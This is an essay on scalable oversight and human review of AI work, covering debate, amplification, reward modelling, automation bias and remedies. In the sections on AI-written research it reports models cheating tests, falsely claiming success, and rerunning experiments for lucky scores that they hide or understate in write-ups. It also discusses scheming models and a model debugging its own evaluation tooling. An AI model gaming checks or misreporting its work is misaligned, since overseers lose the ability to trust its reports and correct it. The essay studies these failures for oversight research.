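However, people and an AI can judge more accurately together than either does alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared human raters with an AI fact-checker at judging whether 1,918 sentences from a model's answers were accurate. The AI, which could use a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, and groups of human raters were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

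The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, which is not a reliable difference. With this kind of help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

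When an AI gives the rater quotations instead of a verdict, she has to draw her own conclusion rather than just agree with the AI's. But she still depends on the AI to choose the quotations, so she could be misled if it left out an important one.

The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and showing individuals quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that tests its AI help on beginners may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

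### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran it in three steps:

1. The judge chooses between two statements about a scientific or technological development, and gives a level of confidence.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn. From the second round on, they can answer each other's earlier arguments.
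3. The judge chooses again.

In the second step, the judge depends on the AIs for nearly everything she learns about the subject. But she can't just defer to them, as she could to a single adviser, because two equally capable AIs disagree. Each debater also has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. An AI that had to argue that the refund function is faulty, for example, would have a reason to look for an order that breaks it, such as one returned in two parcels. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

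The study's five experiments included 507 people, 92 of them in the main debate condition. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

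The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is. The judges' initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so random second answers would have raised it by almost nine points. The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped, because 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way, which random answers would be unlikely to produce. With the single adviser, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet people became more confident.

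The comparison puts the single adviser at somewhat of a disadvantage. It argued for the false statement in about half of the sessions, so anyone who always believed it would be right about half of the time. An ordinary assistant is wrong less often. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups, 57.6% against 48.8%, could also be due to chance, because so few people took part.

The transfer result is weaker. These judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their final accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and they answered different questions before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related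 questions, but the data are also compatible with no transfer.

### What limits debate

A judge who uses debate still depends on AI. In the experiment, one of the two statements was always true, but in ordinary use both debaters could defend wrong answers or miss the same problem, particularly if they are copies of one model. For example, if neither considers an order returned in two parcels, the judge will not hear about it.

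A debater may also win by being persuasive instead of right. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win, but they cite research in which AI debaters trained against an AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. It is also unclear whether replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would help. In their own experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

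Earlier results with human judges are mixed too. Debate has helped most when debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. In the Google DeepMind experiments, raters who saw two opposing AI-generated cases did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the cases.

A more demanding approach lets AI arguments guide the review but does not count them as evidence. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) set out a protocol in which a person accepts a claim only after doing enough checks herself. Suppose each check has at most a 50% chance of passing a false claim, whatever the AI says. If she performs five such checks correctly, a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 (about 3%) chance of passing them all. The protocol also allows for mistakes in her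 checking. However, it is theoretical, and its simulations used AI models in place of people.

Some mathematical claims come with checks like this, but the claim that the refund function handles every return correctly does not, because nobody knows how likely a given test is to expose a fault. The colleague can still ask the model for an order that would break the function and run that order himself, so that the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's argument is.

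## AI training and safety research that rely on human collaborators

If the programmer's colleague wrongly approves the refund function, the shop loses some postage money. The same kind of mistake can spread further when a developer trains an AI model on people's verdicts, because that model may then help people judge the next one. Two scalable oversight proposals from 2018 work this way. In iterated amplification, the human produces answers together with an AI, and in recursive reward modelling, she judges with an AI's help.

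### Learning from answers that a person and an AI made together

In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate answers that a person produced with the help of copies of that same model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
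3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer by itself.
5. The person uses copies of the improved model on harder questions.

At first the model answers at random and the person does all the useful work. Later she mostly coordinates copies of the model. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and then generates the training data in her place. Nobody gives the first model a separate definition of a good answer, so the only standard it can learn is the one implicit in her choices.

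Suppose the programmer trains a model this way to review code for online shops. In the first round, she asks whether the refund function is correct. She splits this into questions about discounts, rounding and the postage on a returned parcel, because she assumes that every return arrives in one. The copies answer all three correctly, so she concludes that the function is correct, and the model learns to give that answer. In the second round, she asks whether the shop's whole returns system is ready to launch. One of her smaller questions is whether the refund function is correct, and the model immediately answers yes. She no longer sees the three questions behind that answer, so she is even less likely to notice that a fourth is missing, and the model learns to answer that the whole system is ready.

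The error in the first round was in how she split the question, and the copies made no mistake. The model that imitates her would probably also leave out split returns when it reviews other shops' code.

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, since the answers of ten copies that together do 10% better than one are still worth learning from. The assumption only concerns overall performance, though, and a team can do better overall while getting every split return wrong.

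*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an added safeguard, in which the person and the model together also oversee the model as it changes. The pair that produced the training answers would then check what the model learned from them. The programmer would ask the new model about discounts and rounding, and its answers would pass the check.

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers. However, a hand-written program stood in for the person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks well enough for the method to work.

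### Judging with assistants from earlier rounds

In recursive reward modelling, a person rates an AI's work instead of helping to write it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes starting with tasks that the person can judge unaided. Her ratings train a reward model, which in turn trains an agent. That agent then helps her rate a more capable agent's work on a harder task, for example by summarising the work or checking one part of it. In one example, an agent writes a research paper, and an assistant checks whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately. With each round, the person does less of the evaluation herself and relies more on her assistants.

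The programmer's mistake would spread differently here. Suppose she first trains an assistant to comment on refund code, and one of its comments is about what happens when an order comes back in two parcels. She thinks that never happens and rates the comment as irrelevant, so the assistant learns to leave such comments out. Then she trains an agent to write complete returns systems and uses the assistant to help her rate them. The agent's system refunds the postage twice for an order returned in two parcels, but the assistant doesn't mention it. She gives the system a high rating, and the reward model learns to score such code highly.

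The fault could also get worse during training. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects one aspect of a task, the new agent might optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the programmer likes short code, for example, the agent might learn to drop other checks on unusual returns. In a video game example they reproduce, an agent was trained against a fixed reward model, and the model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while its real score plummeted. A person who keeps giving feedback during training can correct this, but only if she notices it.

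The proposal assumes that a model can learn what people want accurately enough from their feedback, and that for many tasks, judging the result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give peer review as an example of the second assumption, since assessing a research result often takes much less work than obtaining it.

Peer review is also unreliable, even though judging a paper is easier than doing the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how, in both 2014 and 2021, the leading AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and rerunning the review would have reversed about half of the acceptances.

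### Whether errors grow or die out

Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes accumulate from round to round or get smaller. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the catch rate. Suppose every round adds two new errors that nobody catches, and each error left over from the previous round causes three more. If the person catches a share *c* of those inherited errors, then:

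**errors left = 2 + 3 × (1 − *c*) × errors left in the previous round**

| Round | Errors left if she catches 80% | Errors left if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 14.9 |

The number of errors levels off at five if the catch rate is 80%, but keeps growing if it is 60%. The threshold is two-thirds, where each old error leads to exactly one new one. A modest drop in the catch rate, which might be tolerable in a single check, can therefore cause errors in a training loop to keep growing instead of leveling off.

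The model overestimates how well a co-producer catches errors because it assumes she has the same chance of catching every inherited error. In both of the programmer's training loops, the second error came from the same assumption as the first, so she had almost no chance of catching it.

In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the model was slightly less accurate on questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer depended on several others and their errors accumulated. If a model gets 98% of the simplest questions right and each harder question needs two correct answers from the level below, uncorrected errors reduce accuracy to 96%, then 92%, then 85% over the next three levels. In the experiments, the model kept training at every level, which prevented losses this large.

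### The argument about AI-written safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan for a higher-stakes loop, in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next model is safe. Human researchers and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, that model is deployed and helps to assess its successor.

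Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research:

1. A safety assessment depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a test on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one.
2. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, and such errors are probably harder to find in AI-written research than in human research.
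3. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose such errors. Here, the practical failure could be a dangerous model that people have already deployed.
4. People could therefore deploy a dangerous model while sincerely believing it to be safe.

Human scientists have also often been confidently wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. The second step therefore needs reasons why AI would make the problem worse, and Bowkis and colleagues give several.

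One reason is that training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. This reason applies most strongly when approval is the main training signal. If a program can check the result, as with much code, training can also remove errors that people would have missed.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and a reviewer might not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Once somebody has seen this mistake, a simple search will find it, so the main difficulty is mistakes that nobody has seen yet.

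People may be unable to follow some arguments, perhaps because those arguments use concepts that humans don't have. Reviewers could reject any argument they can't follow, but they might then have to reject the only correct solution. This worry applies more to future systems than to present ones.

Finally, AI-written papers may share errors, because the agents that write them share weights and training data. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of wrongly indicating that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false and makes them all wrong, the chance is at least one in twenty. A reviewer who checks every paper competently but treats their errors as independent could therefore be far too confident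 in their combined conclusion.

The argument is mostly theoretical, though Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models mislead people. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Agents that wrote research papers

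Kirgis and colleagues tested how experts judge AI-written research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agents had done all the engineering but gave up on promising ideas after small, weak experiments.

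Unlike most reviewers, these had spent months on the same question, so they knew it about as well as a co-author would, but they had no part in the agent's paper. Although they knew that an AI had written it and may have preferred their own approach, their verdicts suggest that experts who know a question this well can still see what is wrong with AI-written research.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found. However, it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside AI tool that was more lenient than the others. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

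Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found write-ups that were more misleading. At the research group Epoch AI, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. After an adjustment for training speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

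Both models nevertheless reported inflated results, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless technique's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own. Both write-ups also understated how much the techniques owed to existing work.

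Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents often abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may come from the tasks, since Owen and Bye's models had a score to beat. One study involved two papers and the other involved one technique, so they are weak evidence of how often AI-written research misleads. The results may also soon be out of date. In November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that models' abilities in this area are rising fast (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

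### When the reviewer is also a co-author

Bowkis and colleagues write about human reviewers in general. No experiment has tested whether their argument extends to reviewers who helped write the research.

Training an AI on human approval favours errors that people generally overlook. A co-author also rejects the drafts whose faults she can see, so the faults that remain tend to be ones she herself misses.

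A human collaborator may do better at catching errors that don't resemble human ones. After months with an agent, she might know that it gives files careless names or reruns experiments until the score improves. But she might also have become so used to these habits that she no longer objects to them.

An argument that is too hard to follow may be more dangerous for a human collaborator who developed it with an AI than for an outsider. If she accepted each step as the AI produced it, she could mistake her memory of agreeing for an understanding of the whole argument. Someone who reads the finished argument may be quicker to admit that they can't follow it.

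The human collaborator's greatest weakness as an overseer is probably that she shares errors with the model. If she writes ten papers with one model, all ten may contain her assumptions, and some of those may have come from the model, since writing with a slanted assistant can change people's opinions. Her approval then adds little evidence beyond what the model has already supplied.

But a co-author can also know things the finished paper leaves out. Sol's write-up doesn't mention the reruns, but a co-author who had followed the experiments would know how many there had been. An outsider can also learn this from the records, as Owen and Bye did by reading the models' transcripts.

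### Models that help to build and evaluate themselves

AI companies already rely on work that people and AI produce together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Claude also automatically reviews proposed changes before they are merged. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, including to run experiments. The Import AI newsletter article *Automating AI Research* (2026) says that people at leading laboratories increasingly use AI to write tests and check code too.

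Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Engineers had missed these bugs, so an AI reviewer can catch some that people don't. But the estimate doesn't include false alarms, and it covers only known incidents, so it can't show how many undiscovered bugs the reviewer would miss.

Another of Anthropic's measures depends on engineers' ability to notice errors. Staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, and the company treats this as clear evidence that Claude's code works. But staff would also correct Claude less often if they had become less attentive. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, 76% in May 2026, has a similar weakness, because a Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did the job without needing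 corrections. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, since scores on outside benchmarks rose too, but both figures would also improve if people simply missed more errors.

Anthropic's agents have also carried out a safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while the agents closed 97%. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. This is an example of the problem in Bowkis and colleagues' first step, because an excellent score on a convenient test was weaker evidence about the models that matter than it seemed.

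Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses that the company, short of time before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, used the model to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, objects that Anthropic admits this circularity but does not resolve it.

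There is no evidence that the debugging distorted any result. An innocent mistake is also possible, and the engineers who worked on the fix with Claude would have had to catch it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even tasks with a clear right answer, as debugging seems to be, contain many small judgement calls.

The company's separate risk report on the same model is a real example of an overall safety assessment. Anthropic argues there that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), which reviewed the report from outside, lists among its main claims that Anthropic's tests found no dangerous hidden goals and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. These claims are not independent reasons for confidence, because finding no hidden goals means little if the model can hide them from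 the tests.

METR did not help write the assessment, so it did not have a co-author's attachment to it. But METR's evidence included Anthropic's report and system card, so an error in the underlying tests could mislead METR too.

### Whether every judgement has to be reliable

Both 2018 proposals allow for human error. Christiano and colleagues require only that the human–AI team do somewhat better than the model alone. Leike and colleagues suggest that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, might stop small errors from growing. A defender of these designs can therefore argue that individual judgements may be unreliable as long as their errors are unsystematic and cancel out, or are detectable and can be corrected in a later step.

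Random errors largely cancel out when judgments are combined. If nine people each have a 70% chance of judging an answer correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Random errors in training data can be similarly harmless, as Wu found with a small share of randomly reversed labels. More reviewers would also help with the disagreements at NeurIPS, to the extent that those were random.

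Majority voting makes systematic errors worse. If each person has only a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of nine people is right about 10% of the time.

Some of a co-producer's errors are her own, and others come from the AI. The programmer's mistaken belief about parcels is her own, and in a group of nine programmers someone would probably know that customers split their returns. But everyone who works with the same model may pick up its errors. In the study of 416 raters, people with AI help did worse than unaided people on the items the model got wrong. Adding more raters with the same help would not cancel those errors.

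Whether errors can be detected depends on the task. In Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path puzzle, the program could check whether the next point on a suggested path was connected to the current one, and it reported that it had no answer if the points weren't connected. The shop's accounts would eventually show the double refunds. Some safety research can also be tested this way, since applying the weak-supervision result to larger models revealed its limits. But nobody can safely test whether a model would do serious harm by giving it a real opportunity to do so.

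The reply is therefore convincing for code and for experiments that others can repeat, but much weaker for the final judgement that a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods assume one person can judge each smaller question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about, for example, how much weight an experiment deserves. They agree that splitting a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It is unknown how often this is true in safety research.

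One proposal is to run experiments on research problems that people have already solved but the models have not seen, varying how people and agents divide the work and the reviewing. Such experiments could also have several human–AI teams work on the same problem and compare the errors each team fails to catch. Combining the teams' judgements would help if they mostly missed different errors, but if they missed the same ones, their agreement would give false reassurance.

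## Ways to make the check more independent

The remedy depends on why the co-producer missed the error. If the programmer approved the refund function because she was sick of looking at it, a day's break might be enough. But if she approved it because she assumes that every return arrives in one parcel, only a person or a test that doesn't depend on that assumption will expose the double postage refund.

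### A separate reviewer

A second person can deal with most of the causes at once, because he has not already missed the errors, has no choices of his own to defend, and did not form his idea of a correct refund while working with the agent. But he can lose much of this independence before he reads any of the code.

Suppose the programmer sends her colleague the function and tells him in a summary that it handles discount codes, rounds the total and refunds the postage on the returned parcel. He tests all three, finds that they work, and approves the function. The summary is accurate, but he has picked up her assumption that there is only one parcel. If he had started from the shop's refund policy and listed the orders he wanted to try, he might have thought to test a return with two parcels. He could still have read her summary afterwards to learn which versions she rejected and why.

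Relying on an AI can similarly narrow a reviewer's view. One of the two engineers Manji questioned let review agents read the changed code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings before posting them. Manji points out that someone working this way examines only the problems the agent raised, and may overlook the same things as the agent.

Both engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran the test for an agent-built change five times, and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed. They said reviews had added little when they only confirmed what those checks showed, or when the reviewer read only the changes.

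A reviewer's objection can also get lost. The same engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji advises putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

Requiring a second person's approval slows work down. At Manji's company, the median time from proposing a change to merging it rose from one hour to almost 22 hours when such a rule took effect. The team changed several other things in the same weeks, so the rule may explain only part of the increase.

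### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act covers both automation bias and checks by two people, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply such a system in a way that lets overseers stay alert to the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying" on what it produces. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

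The two-person rule is much narrower and covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, which could determine how independent the second check is.

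None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties would almost certainly not cover a coding agent that writes refund functions.

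Awareness is also a weak remedy. People who knew their writing assistant was biased still moved towards its opinions, and an overseer who knows about automation bias may have only a minute for each case. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias because it focuses on providers, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce.

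### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is a remedy for automation bias and anchoring that keeps the same checker but makes her think before she accepts the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an early success with 199 people recruited online.

Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise that ingredient and picked another one. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three cognitive forcing methods, in which they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. These methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

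| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right answers more than threefold. But people working without any AI still did much better, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost by using the AI.

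Forcing made almost no difference over all the questions. Since the AI was right on three quarters of them, the averages imply that on those questions people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an explanation and 67% with forcing. This small gap may be chance, but it suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good suggestions. If the AI were wrong in only one case out of fifty, a loss of that size would outweigh the gain, unless a missed error did far more harm than a false alarm.

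People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff may avoid them. The benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance.

Forcing did not help in a more difficult medical task. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, though 37.5% were final-year medical students. Everyone learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it correctly classified nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last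 ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before hearing each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first classified 52% of the sounds correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first.

The participants' unaided first answers were no less accurate in the later blocks than in the first, and once the AI became unreliable, these answers were more accurate than their final ones. So participants had often reached the right diagnosis and then dropped it. They had also become less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5%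 did so when asked about changes.

The last block is weak evidence that forcing does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so on its own it could well be chance. However, the groups did differ significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an additional sign of a malfunction, so we can't tell whether the wrong verdicts or the mismatched pictures had more effect.

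The results may differ because people could settle a disagreement about a meal by looking at the plate again. Someone who thinks she heard a murmur, and then learns that a 96% accurate AI disagrees, can replay the recording but may be no surer afterwards. If this is right, forcing should help programmers more than it helped the physicians, because a programmer who disagrees with an agent can usually run the code.

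A co-producer can't easily answer before seeing the agent's answer, though, because she watched it take shape. Before the agent starts, the programmer could write down which orders she will test and how much each customer should get back. That would protect her standard from the agent's influence, but it wouldn't add cases she hadn't thought of, such as a return in two parcels.

### A break before the check

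Delay should weaken overfamiliarity and the wish to be finished. In the essay experiments, writers no longer did worse on their own work after two weeks. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait worked about as well as their other methods, but their participants were waiting for a suggestion, not taking a break from something they had made. None of these experiments had people return to work they had produced with an AI, so we can only guess how much a night's sleep would help the programmer.

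Waiting may help the programmer see the work afresh, but it also takes time and could leave her less sure where to look. People who tried to recall after a week which ideas had come from an AI were often wrong. She can avoid some of this problem by noting, before she stops for the day, what she rejected and which of the agent's proposals she accepted without much thought.

### Records of who wrote what

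Automatic records remedy that kind of forgetting. Relying on people to label AI work is not enough. Of 657 merged changes that Manji attributes to agents, only 229 carried a label, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from the technical lead's account without one. Manji was able to check 342 of those against saved transcripts and found that an agent had opened 330 of them.

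The transcripts were much more informative than the labels, but the coding tool deleted them after about 30 days. They also leave out the most important step, which is the programmer thinking about what the agent proposed. A transcript might show only that the agent proposed running the refund function for each parcel and that the programmer replied "fine".

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only people give approval, and recording each decision through a channel that agents cannot use. This takes some setup, and someone has to store transcripts that may contain confidential material. Manji did not measure whether better records help reviewers find more errors. One engineer said that knowing an agent had prepared a change made no difference to the review.

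### Planted errors

An organisation can counter complacency by planting known errors in the work people check and telling them afterwards what they missed. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends planting errors to measure how often reviewers catch them, and setting thresholds at which the AI has to defer to a person. This is a proposal without test results, but it would give an organisation an estimate of its own catch rate, which ordinary logs can't provide.

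Some indirect evidence suggests that feedback helps. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice may explain part of the improvement. The effect may also fade quickly, since the same programmers did much better right after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between.

A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and catching 80 out of 100 only narrows the range to between 71% and 87%. Someone has to invent the errors, make them convincing and remove them all before release. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more correct work, so the organisation needs to count false alarms as well.

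A test with planted errors would probably overstate how well a co-producer catches the errors already in the work. People were quicker to notice words that a program had altered in their own passages than in a stranger's, and an error planted in the refund function after the programmer finished would stand out in the same way. She might catch nine in ten planted errors and still miss the double refund. Her team also can't plant that error if nobody on it has thought of a return in two parcels.

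### Training in AI literacy

Training people to be wary of AI seems to be one of the weaker remedies. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy session "did not significantly reduce over-reliance" among students. The students also ignored correct recommendations more often. If people accept about as much bad advice as before and reject more good advice, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

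Longer courses may do better than a single short session, but the result fits the cover-letter experiment, where explaining the writing assistant more fully did not help people avoid its mistakes. The module suggests a narrower habit of asking an AI that criticizes a person or a piece of work for the exact words its criticism rests on, then looking them up in the original. It describes this as a sensible precaution, not a proven remedy.

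The EU has softened its rule on staff training. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the July 2026 changes, they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. One reason the EU gave was the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

### A proof that a computer checked

For some work, people can hand most of the checking to a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

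Nobody had to, because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel can check that every step follows from the ones before. Alpöge had as much reason as any co-producer to want the work to be right, but the kernel's result doesn't depend on what he wanted or overlooked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after confirming four things:

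1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. Alpöge's files compile without errors. Dozens of people tried this and got the same result.
3. The theorem in those files is exactly the formal statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Computers can compile, compare and check steps, but people have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. If someone mistakenly wrote a formal version that covered only points with a real part greater than one, the proof would be easy, because mathematicians have long known that the function is never zero there. Lean would accept the proof, even though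 it would show nothing about the hypothesis.

In this case, other people had written the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll formalised it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in Lean and number theory vetted it. Alpöge and Claude therefore had to meet a standard that was already fixed. The programmer, by contrast, worked out much of what her function should do while steering the agent.

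The proof could also have relied on an unproved assumption. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, searched the files for such assumptions and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also explained why the formal theorems express the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalisation.

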